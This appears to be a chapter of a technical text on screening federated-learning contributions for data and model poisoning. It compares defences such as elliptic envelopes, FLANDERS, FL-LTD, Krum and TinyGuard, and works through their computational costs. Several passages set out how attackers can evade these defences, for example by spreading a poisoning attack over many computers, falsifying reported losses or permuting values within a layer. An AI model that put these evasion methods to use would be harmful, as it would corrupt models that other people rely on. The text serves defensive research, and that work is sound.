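*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

When measurements are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance squares the number of standard deviations each one lies from its average, adds the squares and takes the square root. It is more useful when measurements usually rise and fall together, because it also detects unusual combinations. Suppose two measurements have a correlation of 0.8. A contribution that is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. One that is two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of about 6.3 because it breaks the usual pattern, although each value is equally unusual taken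 alone.

In *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020) tested an elliptic envelope at the security company F-Secure, on a model that spots suspicious activity on computers. Each computer counts how often one program starts another and sends its counts to a server, which adds them up. A pair of programs looks suspicious if both are common but one rarely starts the other. Microsoft Word starting the Windows command prompt, for example, is a strong sign of a phishing attack. The shared model sorts all pairs into ten categories, from 1 (ordinary) to 10 (extremely rare).

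An attacker who plans to use a rare pair can try to make the model treat it as ordinary by reporting it a huge number of times. In one test, a single malicious computer raised a pair's total from 24 launches to about 2.7 million, which moved it to category 1. The attacker can also report many unrelated rare pairs, so that the planned pair looks less rare by comparison.

Marchal and colleagues chose 18 measurements with these two attacks in mind. For each category from 2 to 10, the server computes the share of a computer's launches that fall into it and the share that comes from its most frequent pair. They fitted the envelope to 18,291 contributions from one week in September 2020, which they assumed were honest. The envelope needs no estimate of *f*, but it has a setting called contamination, which is the share of training data to treat as possibly abnormal. A lower setting gives a larger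 ellipse and fewer flags.

In the main tests, the server screened 3,149 contributions, of which 1,000 were poisoned. The envelope caught all 1,000 in both attacks, for each of five pairs of programs. Precision was 85% to 87% against the first attack and over 99% against the second. Marchal and colleagues used a contamination of 0.05 for the first attack and 0.001 for the second, so the difference in precision does not show that the second is easier to tell from honest behaviour. An adapted version of Auror, using the same 18 measurements, caught 66% to 100% of the poisoned contributions, with a precision of 62% to 72%.

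The gap widened when an attacker spread the first attack over several computers, so that each had to report fewer false launches. With 50 malicious computers, the envelope found all 50 for four of the pairs and 49 for the fifth. Auror found 7 to 47 and wrongly flagged more than 500 honest computers. Its two-way split works badly when one group should have 50 members and the other about 3,000.

Robust aggregation did not help much either. Most pairs of programs appear on fewer than ten of the 3,149 computers, so a few attackers can outnumber the honest computers that report a given pair. In nearly every case, five attackers were enough to defeat both the median and averages that leave out the largest values. The envelope avoids this problem because it scores whole profiles, and every computer supplies one.

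The perfect detection rates call for some caution because the same people designed both the attacks and the measurements used to detect them. Marchal and colleagues hoped the envelope would also catch attacks they had not thought of, but an attacker who knew the 18 measurements could try to keep them all within normal bounds.

*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) reports that F-Secure then ran the envelope on live contributions for three months. The company fitted it once, to about 250,000 contributions from seven days. No attack was under way, so the trial measured only false flags. At the lenient contamination setting of 0.001, the server flagged between 20 and 80 of more than 40,000 contributions a day, or 0.05% to 0.2%. In an earlier, smaller test with nine attacks, that setting had caught 4,477 of 4,500 poisoned contributions.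 Even 23 misses matter, because a lone attacker needs only one undetected contribution to succeed.

Most of the flagged computers in the live trial were flagged only once. A few dozen were flagged between 10 and 45 times, and the company examined 20 of these. Five were servers repeating maintenance tasks, four ran rare but harmless software, three had only just joined, and three were installing or repairing software. One had a fault that made it start the same process repeatedly, one belonged to somebody doing unusual work such as analysing malware, and two were undergoing simulated attacks by security testers. The last showed nothing abnormal. Patel considers it desirable to exclude the faulty computer and the three running malicious processes, even though nobody was using them to try to poison the model.

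### Reconstruction error

An elliptic envelope needs a short list of measurements because its covariance matrix has an entry for every pair. Eighteen measurements give 324 entries, but the 1,663,370 parameters of the digit recogniser described earlier would give about 2.8 trillion. Marchal and colleagues could summarise a contribution in 18 numbers because they understood what each count meant, but nobody understands a neural network's parameters that well.

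An autoencoder can learn the summary from examples. It is a neural network with a narrow middle layer that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. The server trains it on honest contributions until it rebuilds them well. A later contribution with a different structure does not fit the compressed form, so the rebuilt version differs from the original. The score is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the two:

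error = |*x* − rebuilt *x*|²

Suppose honest contributions have two values and the second is always twice the first, as in (1, 2) or (3, 6). These contributions lie on a line, so an autoencoder that compresses each one to a single number can store its position on the line and rebuild it perfectly. If an attacker sends (3, −1), the closest the autoencoder can get is (0.2, 0.4), the nearest point on the line, and the squared error is 9.8.

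The same autoencoder rebuilds (10, 20) without error, although that vector is ten times as long as (1, 2). A contribution can therefore follow the normal pattern and still have far too much influence, so the server should limit its length separately, as FLAME does. This autoencoder flags departures from the main direction of variation and ignores distance along it, whereas DnC flags contributions that lie far out along that direction.

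The method does not need *f*, but it must be trained on enough honest contributions to cover the ways they vary. Like GShield, it is vulnerable to attackers who take part from the start. The server can avoid this by generating training examples from its own data, but the result then depends on how closely those data resemble the contributors' data.

### Comparing contributors with their own past

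A contributor with unusual data may differ from the others in every round but still behave consistently. Gabrielli and colleagues based their defence, FLANDERS, on this idea. The server uses the previous round's contributions to forecast what each contributor will send, and treats a large forecasting error as a sign of attack.

The server arranges the previous round's models in a table with one column per contributor and one row per parameter. The forecast is

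forecast table = *A* × previous table × *B*

where *A* describes how parameters influence one another from round to round and *B* does the same for contributors. The server estimates both from recent rounds by fixing one, finding the best value for the other, and alternating until the fit stops improving. A contributor's score is the squared distance between its actual column and the forecast. If the forecast for one parameter is 1.8, a contributor who sends 1.7 adds 0.01 to its score, while one who sends 5.0 adds 10.24. The server keeps the *k* contributors with the lowest scores.

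It then replaces each excluded contributor's column with either that contributor's earlier column or the current shared model. Without this step, an attacker who kept sending the same poisoned model would soon look predictable, and a contributor who returned to honest behaviour would still look suspicious because of the sudden change.

Gabrielli and colleagues tested whether honest contributors are more predictable by following one honest and one malicious contributor through 50 rounds of training on handwritten digits. They measured how much information each contributor's model in one round carried about its model in the next. The honest contributor was more predictable under all four attacks, and the differences were statistically significant. However, one pair of contributors is limited evidence for a general claim.

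The main experiments used four standard image collections and 100 contributors with heterogeneous data, all of whom took part in every round. With 20 attackers, FLANDERS identified all of them and nobody else in three of the four attacks, including "A Little Is Enough". Against the fourth, which searches for the most damaging update, it found every attacker on one collection, 58% on another and 13% on the remaining two. Choosing 20 contributors at random would catch 20% of the attackers on average, so FLANDERS did worse than random selection on those two collections. With 80 attackers, detection was perfect in all four attacks, and accuracy on digits was 75% to 84%, compared with 11% to 21% for plain averaging.

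FLANDERS would differ from Krum and DnC if it could withstand a malicious majority. However, the results that Gabrielli and colleagues report suggest that it needs to know the number of attackers in advance, although they say it does not. Precision and the true-positive rate are identical in every test, which happens when the server excludes exactly as many contributors as there are attackers. The experiments therefore appear to have set *k* to the true number of honest contributors, which an operator would not know. The attackers also changed at random from round to round. In the tests with 20 attackers, most had behaved honestly in the round before, and such a sudden change is the easiest kind to detect with a forecast.

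Gabrielli and colleagues also tested attackers who run the forecast themselves and send what it predicts. To save computation, FLANDERS examines only 500 randomly chosen parameters. When the attackers had to guess which ones, adding FLANDERS to plain averaging changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points. When they knew, adding it lowered accuracy from 78% to 65% on digits and from 25% to 10% on small colour photographs, probably because the server kept the attackers and excluded honest contributors. It is therefore worth keeping the choice of parameters secret. *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, an expanded account of the method by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, reports that detection remained perfect with as few as 100 parameters.

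FLANDERS needs contributors who return, because the server has no forecast for a newcomer and must instead use the distance between that contributor's model and the current shared one. In the first round, the server has no forecasts at all and must rely on another defence, such as Krum. Phones seldom take part in consecutive rounds, and Gabrielli and colleagues accept that in such a system their method becomes a rule of thumb much like Krum. They recommend it for federations of tens to hundreds of members.

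### Watching the reported error

A much simpler record of the past is a single number per round. In FL-LTD, a defence by Bhaskar, B and V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, each contributor reports its loss, the average error of its model on its own training data. The server computes the relative change since the previous round:

change = |current loss − previous loss| / (previous loss + ε)

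where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The server flags a contributor if the change exceeds an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags one whose loss barely changes while still high, which may mean that the contributor is not really training. A fall from 0.80 to 0.72 is a change of 0.1, while a jump from 0.80 to 2.40 is a change of 2. With thresholds of, say, 0.01 and 0.5, only the jump leads to a flag.

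FL-LTD reduces a flagged contributor's weight for a fixed number of rounds instead of excluding it, and restores full weight if it causes no further alarm. With five contributors and a reduced weight of 0.1, its share of the average falls from 20% to about 2.4%. This stops an attacker from regaining its influence after one round of good behavior, without permanently shutting out an honest contributor that had one bad round.

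Bhaskar and colleagues tested FL-LTD on handwritten digits over 20 rounds with five contributors, one of them malicious. Final accuracy was 84% with FL-LTD and 41% with plain averaging. The paper does not give a false-positive rate. The malicious contributor falsified its reported loss, but plain averaging does not use reported losses, so a false report alone could not have lowered the accuracy to 41%. The paper does not explain what else the contributor did.

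A more serious weakness is that the server relies on losses that contributors report themselves, so an attacker can send a poisoned update together with a loss that falls as smoothly as everyone else's. FL-LTD may still be useful for finding contributors with faulty equipment or software, who have no reason to misreport their losses.

### Testing the effect on the model

All these scores measure whether a contribution looks unusual. If the server has trustworthy test data that no contributor supplied, it can instead measure whether a contribution does harm. The with-and-without test in NIST's catalogue, usually called rejection on negative impact, does this for training examples. It comes from research on spam filters.

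In that setting, the server trains one filter on a small trusted set of emails and another on the same set plus the new email, then compares them on held-out messages. If the first filter classifies 46 of 50 messages correctly and the second only 39, the server rejects the new email, ideally after repeating the comparison with other trusted sets to check that the difference was not due to chance. An attacker might send spam full of everyday words, which teaches the filter to block legitimate messages that contain them. The test can catch such an email even if it doesn't look strange, because it measures the email's effect on the filter's accuracy.

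Error-rate rejection applies the same principle to model updates. The server combines all the contributions into a new model and measures its error on the test data. It then leaves out one contribution at a time, combines the rest and measures again. If the error is 8% with everyone, 8.1% without contributor A and 5% without contributor B, then A is slightly helpful and B adds three percentage points of error. The server removes the *f* contributions that add the most error, so it needs an estimate of *f* as well as the test data. It also has to test a separate model for each contribution. Another version compares the loss instead of the error rate, which can reveal damage before any of the model's answers change.

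Leaving out one contribution at a time works best against a lone attacker. If several attackers send similar updates, removing one may make little difference because the others still damage the model, so each may look almost harmless. The server could test contributions in groups, but it would have to know which ones belong together.

The need for clean data is a greater obstacle in practice. Gabrielli and colleagues raise this objection to FLTrust, a defence in which the server trains on its own data set and judges contributors' updates against the result. This makes the server a participant in the training, which ordinary federated learning does not require. A hospital federation might agree on a shared set of test scans, but a hospital that contributes children's scans would get no credit for them if the test set had none. The test set also would not reveal a backdoor unless it contained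 the trigger.

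## Why does the cost grow with the number of contributions, and what lowers it?

Krum computes the distance between every pair of contributions in a round, and FLAME computes the cosine similarity of every pair. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of contributions, so a method that takes a fraction of a second with ten hospitals can delay a round with thousands of phones. Some other methods don't compare pairs, though a few of them are slower in practice for other reasons.

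### Counting the operations

With five contributions, the server compares the first with four others, the second with the three that remain, and so on, which makes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 pairs. With *n* contributions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

Each comparison runs through all *d* values. To find the squared distance between (1, 2, 5) and (2, 0, 4), the server subtracts one from the other to get −1, 2 and 1, squares these to get 1, 4 and 1, and adds them up to get 6. That is about three operations per value, so the whole round takes

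3*d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ≈ 1.5 × *d* × *n*²

operations. Cosine similarity needs about 2*d* operations per pair once the server has worked out the length of each contribution, so its cost grows in the same way.

The table shows the result for a model with 11 million parameters, about the size of the image-recognition network ResNet-18, at 4 bytes per value.

| Contributions | Pairs | Operations to compare all pairs | Operations to average | Size of all contributions |
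|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1.5 billion | 0.11 billion | 0.44 GB |
| 100 | 4,950 | 163 billion | 1.1 billion | 4.4 GB |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 16.5 trillion | 11 billion | 44 GB |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 1,650 trillion | 110 billion | 440 GB |

With 1,000 contributions, comparing all pairs takes about 1,500 times as much work as averaging. If the number of contributions grows tenfold, averaging takes ten times as much work and comparing all pairs takes a hundred times as much. A machine that sustains a trillion operations a second would need about 16 seconds per round for 1,000 contributions and 27 minutes for 10,000. Over 1,000 rounds, the total would be less than five hours for 1,000 contributions and 19 days for 10,000.

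Krum also has to sort the distances, but the computation this takes does not depend on *d*, so with millions of parameters nearly all the work is in calculating the distances. The server can calculate them once and reuse them, even when it selects several contributions one after another (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026, *LiBRA*).

Memory use grows too. A server that only averages can add each contribution to a running total as it arrives and then discard it, so the total takes up 44 MB however many contributors there are. To compare pairs, the server has to keep all 1,000 contributions, or 44 GB, until the last one arrives. They don't all have to be in fast memory at once, because a squared distance is a sum over parameters. The server can load the first million values of every contribution from disk, add up their share of each distance, and move on to the next million. Methods that rely on past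 behaviour need further storage. If FoolsGold kept a running total of every parameter for each of the 1,000 contributors, it would need another 44 GB, and more for contributors who did not take part in the round.

### Methods that do not compare pairs

Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, FLAME and DeepSight need work on the order of *n*²*d*, but the work for many other defences grows only in proportion to *n*. The median looks at one parameter at a time and never compares whole contributions. Auror also clusters one parameter at a time, and FLTrust compares each contribution with a single reference. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging, and the sorting this requires makes its work grow slightly faster than *n*. Papers that propose defences needing less computation often describe the older ones as quadratic in general. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar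 and Aghapour, 2026), for example, states that existing defences typically need work on the order of *n*²*d*. Doubling the number of parameters only doubles Krum's work, because the formula contains *d* only once, although *TinyGuard* describes this growth as quadratic too.

A method's growth rate does not show how long it takes at a given size. Zhang and colleagues timed the defences in their benchmark over 300 rounds of training LeNet-5, a small digit recogniser, with 50 contributors. The table gives their measured times as multiples of the time for plain averaging, next to the growth rates they list. In the growth rates, *s* is the number of parameters a method selects for analysis, and *T* is the number of times it repeats an approximation.

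| Method | Growth of the work | Time (averaging = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | *dn*² | 1,710,000 |
| FoolsGold | *sn*² | 1,634 |
| DnC | *s*³ | 735 |
| Auror | *dn* | 194 |
| Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan | *dn*² | 15 to 53 |
| Median | *dn* | 15 to 53 |
| Geometric median | *Tdn* | 15 to 53 |

Auror took at least three times as long as Krum, even though its computation grows linearly with *n* and Krum's grows quadratically. Auror runs a separate clustering for every parameter, while Krum does simple arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which computers do very quickly. By the operation count above, comparing all pairs of 50 contributions should take 74 times as much work as averaging them, so the measured times for Krum and related methods are about what one would expect.

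Unlike the other methods, DeepSight tests every contributed model on up to 20,000 random inputs. With 50 contributors, that can mean a million model runs per round, so the number of pairs has little effect on the total computation. DnC's delay comes from finding the main direction of variation.

Auror's running time stays a fixed multiple of averaging's as *n* grows, while Krum's multiple rises in proportion to *n*. If both scaled according to their formulas from the measured starting points, Krum would become slower than Auror somewhere between 180 and 650 contributors per round. A hospital federation will never have that many contributors, but a phone system might.

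These multiples also make the burden look larger than it is. Averaging 50 contributions to such a small model takes almost no time, so even 50 times as long may be too short to notice.

Attacks also take computing time. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack designed to get past Krum took 97 times as long as normal training, because the attacker runs Krum repeatedly while adjusting its update. "A Little Is Enough" takes much less computation, since it needs only means and standard deviations, so screening that requires a lot of computation does not force attackers to use a lot as well.

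### Screening time and training time

Contributors train at the same time, and the server must then screen their contributions before the next round can begin. Tijani and colleagues measured both steps on the same type of graphics card, with ten contributions per round. Each contributor went through its data ten times.

| Values per contribution | Krum's screening | One contributor's training | Screening as a share of training |
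|---|---|---|---|
| 29,130 | 0.06 s | 1.25 s | 4.6% |
| 552,362 | about 0.15 s | 4.96 s | about 3% |
| 4,909,002 | 0.24 s | 24.11 s | 1.0% |

With ten contributors, then, screening hardly lengthens the round. At the same speed per comparison, the largest model would take about 13 seconds to screen with 100 contributors and 22 minutes with 1,000. A better program could do much more per second, since this one used only a small fraction of the card's capacity and compared each pair twice. (The extrapolated times count each pair once.)

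A rough count shows when screening becomes a burden. For each training example, a simple network uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to produce its answer. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as much work again, so training costs about 6*d* operations per example. If a contributor processes *D* examples in a round, counting repeats, then

cost of comparing all pairs / cost of one contributor's training ≈ 1.5*dn*² / 6*dD* = *n*² / 4*D*

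A larger model increases the computation needed for screening and for training by the same factor, so the ratio between them depends mainly on the number of contributors and how much data each one holds. For eight hospitals that each process 1,000 scans, comparing every pair of contributions takes 1.6% as much computation as one hospital's training. For 1,000 phones that each process 500 examples, it takes 500 times as much as one phone's training, or half as much as all the phones' training together.

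Mahdavi and colleagues argue that older defences become computationally infeasible for models with billions of parameters, but they tested models of up to 22 million parameters and leave timings at the larger scale to future work. Suppose 100 organisations together fine-tune a language model, which means adapting one that is already trained, and each processes a million tokens (words or parts of words) per round. Comparing all pairs of contributions then takes 0.25% as much computation as one organisation's training for that round, whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion.

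Storage is a bigger obstacle. One update to a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 GB at 4 bytes per value, so 100 updates take up 2.8 TB. Many fine-tuning projects avoid this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters has 16.8 million entries. LoRA represents the change to it as the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which have 65,536 entries in total. In the image-recognition model that Mahdavi and colleagues fine-tuned, LoRA reduced a contribution from 22 million values to 220,000. The same reduction to 1% would shrink the 2.8 TB to 28 GB.

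With LoRA, however, the distance between two contributions can be misleading. Doubling every value in one thin table and halving every value in the other leaves their product unchanged, so two contributors can send quite different numbers that make the same change to the model. To compare the actual changes, the server would have to compare the products.

Measurements of other systems fit the expected growth. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes a method whose work grows linearly with *n*. The server took 0.8 seconds to combine 10 contributions and 14.2 seconds to combine 200, so 20 times as many contributions took about 18 times as long. Memory use rose from 340 MB to 2.8 GB. *PRoVeFL* (2026) compared rules in a system where several servers screen the contributions without seeing them, which adds cryptographic work to every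 comparison. A check on the length of each contribution remained fast with 200 contributors, while Krum caused delays that the paper calls prohibitive for large deployments.

### Screening raw examples

When contributors send training examples instead of updates, *n* counts examples, and there are far more of them. Suppose 100 contributors each hold 600 images of handwritten digits. The server has 4,950 pairs to compare if they send updates, but 1.8 billion if they send all 60,000 images. Each image has only 784 values (28 by 28 pixels), so a single comparison takes little computation, but the total is about 4.2 trillion operations, 26 times as many as for 100 updates of 11 million values each.

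Testing the effect of each example takes much more computation. A leave-one-out test of 60,000 images requires 60,000 additional training runs, each omitting one image. If one run takes a minute, the test takes 42 days on one machine. Twice as many images would require twice as many runs, each about twice as long, so the test would take about 167 days. The computation therefore grows with the square of the number of examples, as it does when comparing pairs, but each step is a pass through the whole network.

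One image among 60,000 rarely changes the model's accuracy by more than the random variation between two training runs, so the server would have to repeat each run several times to detect its effect.

The spam-filter test needs less computation because each run uses only a small trusted set and one new email, so each run takes the same time however many emails there are. If a run takes a second, 60,000 emails take about 17 hours. The smaller set also makes the effect of one email easier to see.

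The server could also leave out one contributor at a time. For the 100 contributors in the example, this would take 100 additional runs, or less than two hours. The test works if an attacker has poisoned most of its examples, but a few bad ones among 600 may go unnoticed. When the test finds a harmful contributor, the server has to discard that contributor's good examples too or look for the bad ones separately.

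When contributions are model updates, a leave-one-out test requires no retraining. The server subtracts one contribution from the total, divides by *n* − 1, and tests the resulting model. The work grows linearly with *n*, but each test runs the model on every test example, which takes about 2*d* operations per example. For 1,000 contributions of 11 million values and 10,000 test examples, this comes to at least 220 trillion operations, 13 times as many as comparing all pairs.

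### Comparing fewer values

The simplest way to reduce the work is to examine only part of each contribution. Han, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out! Conditionally Activated Anomaly Detection in Federated Learning*, use only the second-to-last layer, because layers near the output tend to carry a lot of information about what the model has learnt. In one of their networks, this layer has 7,936 of the 1,199,882 parameters, so each comparison takes about 1/150 of the work. The server also stores only about 32 KB per contributor between rounds, instead of 4.8 MB.

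An attacker who knows which layer the server checks can put the harmful change in the others. Han and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the defence, and suggest checking several layers to make evasion harder. This takes more work than checking one layer, but less than checking all of them.

A random sample of parameters is harder to avoid if the server draws it after the contributions have arrived. With 10,000 of 11 million parameters, the comparisons take 1,100 times less work. If an attack changes a large part of the model, such a sample gives a good estimate of the distance between contributions. It gives a poor one if the attack changes only a few parameters. Suppose the change is confined to 100 of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one is

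1 − (1 − 10,000/11,000,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9%

To raise the chance of including at least one altered parameter to 90%, the server would have to sample about 250,000 parameters, which still takes 44 times less work than using them all. But the server can still miss the attack, because one unusual value among 250,000 normal ones has little effect on the distance unless that value is very large.

### Random projection

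Random projection avoids this gap by combining all the parameters into fewer values. In the basic version, the server calculates *p* weighted sums of all *d* values in each contribution, using the same random weights for every contributor. It then compares lists of *p* numbers instead of *d*.

A result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss from 1984 shows how few numbers are enough. In the form that Tijani and colleagues give, a projection exists that changes every squared distance among *n* points by at most a fraction ε if

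*p* ≥ 4 × ln *n* / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 1,000 contributions and a permitted error of 20%, the formula gives *p* ≈ 1,600. Because *p* does not depend on the number of parameters, 1,600 values are enough for a model of any size. With 10,000 contributions, *p* rises only to about 2,100.

Comparing all pairs of these short lists takes only 2.4 billion operations, but calculating the lists takes 35 trillion for 1,000 contributions of 11 million values, because each of the 1,600 sums requires a multiplication and an addition for every parameter. That is about twice as many operations as comparing the original contributions. The projection starts to save work at about 2,400 contributions, and with 10,000 it reduces the total by a factor of about 3.5.

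A sparse projection takes much less computation than a dense one. The server assigns each parameter at random to one of the *p* sums and gives it a random sign. For example, suppose the contribution is (3, 1, −2, 4) and there are two sums. If the first and third values go to the first sum with signs plus and minus, and the second and fourth go to the second sum with signs minus and plus, the result is (3 + 2, −1 + 4) = (5, 3). The projection changes the squared length from 30 to 34. With more sums, the errors tend to be smaller. Each parameter needs only one addition, so projecting all the contributions takes about as much computation as averaging them. With 1,600 sums, the typical error in a squared distance is at most about 3.5%, but a few pairs of contributions may have much larger errors than a dense projection would allow.

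Any such error makes it harder to detect attackers who stay close to the honest contributions. Tijani and colleagues prove how far malicious contributions must be from honest ones to guarantee that Krum selects an honest one. With 1,000 contributions, 100 of them malicious, the distance between any malicious contribution and any honest one must be at least 1.06 times the largest distance between two honest ones. If a projection distorts squared distances by up to 20%, the factor rises to 1.30. A malicious contribution between the two limits might therefore be selected because of the projection.

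Projecting contributions onto too few values harms detection more. Tijani and colleagues also reduced them to 10 values, well below the 111 that the formula gives for ten contributions and a permitted error of 50%. They measured how often a randomly chosen attacker scored as more distant than a randomly chosen honest contributor, where guessing would give 50%. On small colour photographs, with one honest contribution selected per round, this fell from over 99% with all the parameters to about 70% with the projection. On clothing images, it was still 98% with the projection.

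*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports that its method, PDR, speeds up robust aggregation by orders of magnitude and withstands severe attacks when contributors' data are heterogeneous.

### Summaries of what a model does

A server can also compare how the contributed models behave. In LiBRA, each contributor generates ten random inputs for each class, such as a type of clothing, and adjusts them until its model responds as strongly as possible for that class. For each class, it then averages the model's raw scores over the ten inputs and sends the averages to the server with its update. With ten classes, this "fingerprint" has 10 × 10 = 100 values, however large the model is. The server applies Krum to the fingerprints.

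In tests by Tijani and colleagues, ranking attackers by their fingerprints worked almost as well as ranking them by their full contributions, differing by at most 0.6 percentage points on the measure above. The comparison covered only one kind of backdoor, and all contributors drew their data from the same pool.

For the largest model, the server compared 49,090 times fewer values but finished only 8.2 times faster, because starting each comparison took longer than the arithmetic. This saved the server about 0.2 seconds per round, while each contributor spent 18.8 seconds preparing its fingerprint, or 78% of its training time. For the smallest model, preparing the fingerprint took more than twice as long as training. At the measured speeds, the time saved on the server would exceed the added wait only with about 90 or more contributors. Tijani and colleagues acknowledge that their method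 moves work from the server to the contributors instead of reducing it, but they also value it because the server can select contributors without reading their parameters.

Compressing each contribution to a fingerprint of 100 values can let attackers hide harmful changes. In a model with 4.9 million parameters, there are more than four million independent directions in which a small change leaves the fingerprint practically unaltered. An attacker can search these directions for a harmful change, or send a false fingerprint, since contributors compute their own. The server could prevent false fingerprints by computing them itself, but it would need 18.8 seconds for every contribution. Tijani and colleagues did not test either kind of attacker.

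TinyGuard summarises the numbers in a contribution instead of the model's behaviour. The server calculates each contribution's length, its largest value, each layer's share of the total length, the mean, spread and skew of the values, the share of values close to zero, and a few similar statistics. It then takes the median of each statistic across all contributors and flags contributions that are unusually far from these medians. The server reads every value once or a few times and never compares contributions in pairs, so the work grows in proportion to *nd*.

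Mahdavi and colleagues compared TinyGuard with other defences when 20% of 50 contributors were malicious. Averaged over four simple attacks, accuracy on handwritten digits was 96.7% with TinyGuard, 95.9% with the trimmed mean and 75.8% with Krum. On clothing images, using the LoRA model, the figures were 69.9%, 70.4% and 63.5%, in the same order. Overall, TinyGuard did no better than the trimmed mean, which also doesn't compare pairs of contributions. They report that TinyGuard nearly halved total training time, but that on small models the methods sometimes took about equally long.

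They also tested an attacker who knows the defence and tries to match an honest summary. The closer the match, the less the update pointed in the harmful direction, and they conclude that an attacker cannot be both hidden and effective. But none of these statistics depends on the order of the values within a layer. If part of an honest contribution is (0.1, −0.3, 0.5), changing it to (0.5, 0.1, −0.3) in the same layer leaves the summary unchanged. An attacker can therefore take the values from an honest update and rearrange them within each layer, putting the largest ones where the harmful direction has its largest values. This changes where the update points but not its summary. The experiment shows that one search method failed to find such an update, which is much weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

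### Comparing with a single reference

The server can also keep all the parameters but make fewer comparisons. If it compares each contribution with one reference, it needs *n* comparisons instead of *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For 1,000 contributions of 11 million values each, this takes 33 billion operations, about three times as many as averaging.

The reference can be the median of the current contributions, which requires no trusted data. Han and colleagues instead use the average model from the previous round, and flag a contribution if its distance from this model is well above the mean distance. The first round has no previous average, so for that round only they use a version of Krum, which compares every pair of contributions. If attackers influence one round, they also shift the reference for the next.

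Comparing each contribution with a single reference gives the server less information than comparing every pair. It cannot show that several contributions are nearly identical, which is the sign of attack that FoolsGold uses. It can also work poorly when the participants fall into distinct groups. If half the hospitals use one type of scanner and half use another, the average lies between the two groups and resembles neither. Comparing every pair would show that each hospital's contribution is close to several others.

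Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, build their reference from public data. The server first trains a model on part of a public data set and records how its last hidden layer responds to each example. It then trains a second model, the auditor, to recognise normal responses. When a contribution arrives, the server runs the contributed model on the rest of the public data, and the auditor marks each response as normal or abnormal. The server rejects the contribution if the percentage of abnormal responses exceeds

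limit = *h*_test + |*h*_test − *h*_train|

where *h*_train and *h*_test are the percentages for the reference model on the data it was trained on and on the remaining public data. If these are 4% and 6%, the limit is 8%. The server then accepts a contribution with 7% abnormal responses and rejects one with 30%.

Raza and colleagues describe this as the lowest possible complexity, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of contributors. But each contribution requires running the model on every public test example. With 1,000 test examples, this takes at least 2,000*d* operations per contribution, compared with about 1.5*nd* for comparing all pairs. Comparing pairs therefore takes less work in any round with fewer than about 1,300 contributors, which includes every federation of hospitals. The method also needs a public data set that covers every class and that attackers cannot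 alter. Raza and colleagues applied it to heart recordings and to recognising physical activities, and argue that public data are common in many fields.

FL-LTD goes furthest in reducing the work, since the server checks only one number per contributor, though an attacker can falsify it.

### Screening in groups

The server can also average contributions in small groups and compare the averages. Bucketing, one of the defences in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, shuffles the contributions, divides them into groups of equal size, averages each group and then applies a rule such as Krum to the averages. With 1,000 contributions in groups of ten, the server compares 100 averages, which form 4,950 pairs instead of 499,500, or about a hundredth as many. If the group size is fixed, the number of pairs still grows quadratically with the number of contributions.

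One malicious contribution can spoil the average of its whole group. Krum tolerates up to 498 attackers among 1,000 separate contributions. If the server averages those contributions in 100 groups of ten, Krum tolerates only 48 spoiled groups, so 49 attackers in different groups can exceed its limit. When the server forms the groups at random, about 60% of them contain no attacker if 5% of contributors are malicious, and only about 35% if 10% are. When the server rejects a group, it also rejects the contributions of the honest members.

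In a benchmark on small colour photographs, Zhang and colleagues tested label flipping and several kinds of backdoor. On average, the attacks succeeded 63% of the time with Bucketing, 58% with plain averaging and 9% with Krum alone. Bucketing was designed to help with heterogeneous data, not to save time, but the comparison shows that averaging contributions before applying Krum can remove much of Krum's protection.

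The server could instead divide the contributors into groups and screen each group separately. Ten groups of 100 make 49,500 pairs, about a tenth of the original number, and the server can process the groups in parallel. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* suggests a related arrangement for more than 100 contributors, in which local servers combine some contributions before passing the results on. Screening groups separately requires an honest majority in every group. If 400 of 1,000 contributors are malicious, honest contributors are a clear majority overall, but in roughly one round in five at least one of the ten groups will lack an honest majority.

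### Finding suspicious directions in linear time

Some statistical methods, such as DnC, examine all the contributions together without comparing pairs. They look for the direction in which contributions vary most and remove those far out along it. A textbook calculation of this direction starts from the covariance matrix, which would take up 484 TB for 11 million parameters. DnC avoids building this matrix by sampling parameters, but it may miss a change to only a few of them.

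RandEigen, proposed in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), requires computation that grows with *nd*, apart from factors that grow much more slowly. It estimates the direction in which contributions vary most from a randomly reduced version of the data, filters out contributions that stand out along it, and repeats the process on the rest. Older methods of this kind need to know in advance how much honest contributions vary, so that they can stop once the remaining variation is normal. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses RandEigen, explains that the method instead stops when the largest variation changes little from one repetition to the next.

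*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* describes RandEigen as the first method that runs in nearly linear time and also limits the error attackers can cause to the theoretical minimum. This guarantee is stronger than Krum's, so at least in theory a server can have both speed and strong protection. The limit still depends on how much honest contributions vary. When members hold very different data, attackers can shift the result further before the filter finds them, and the filter, like DnC, may exclude unusual honest contributors.

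## What does screening cost when the server may not see single contributions?

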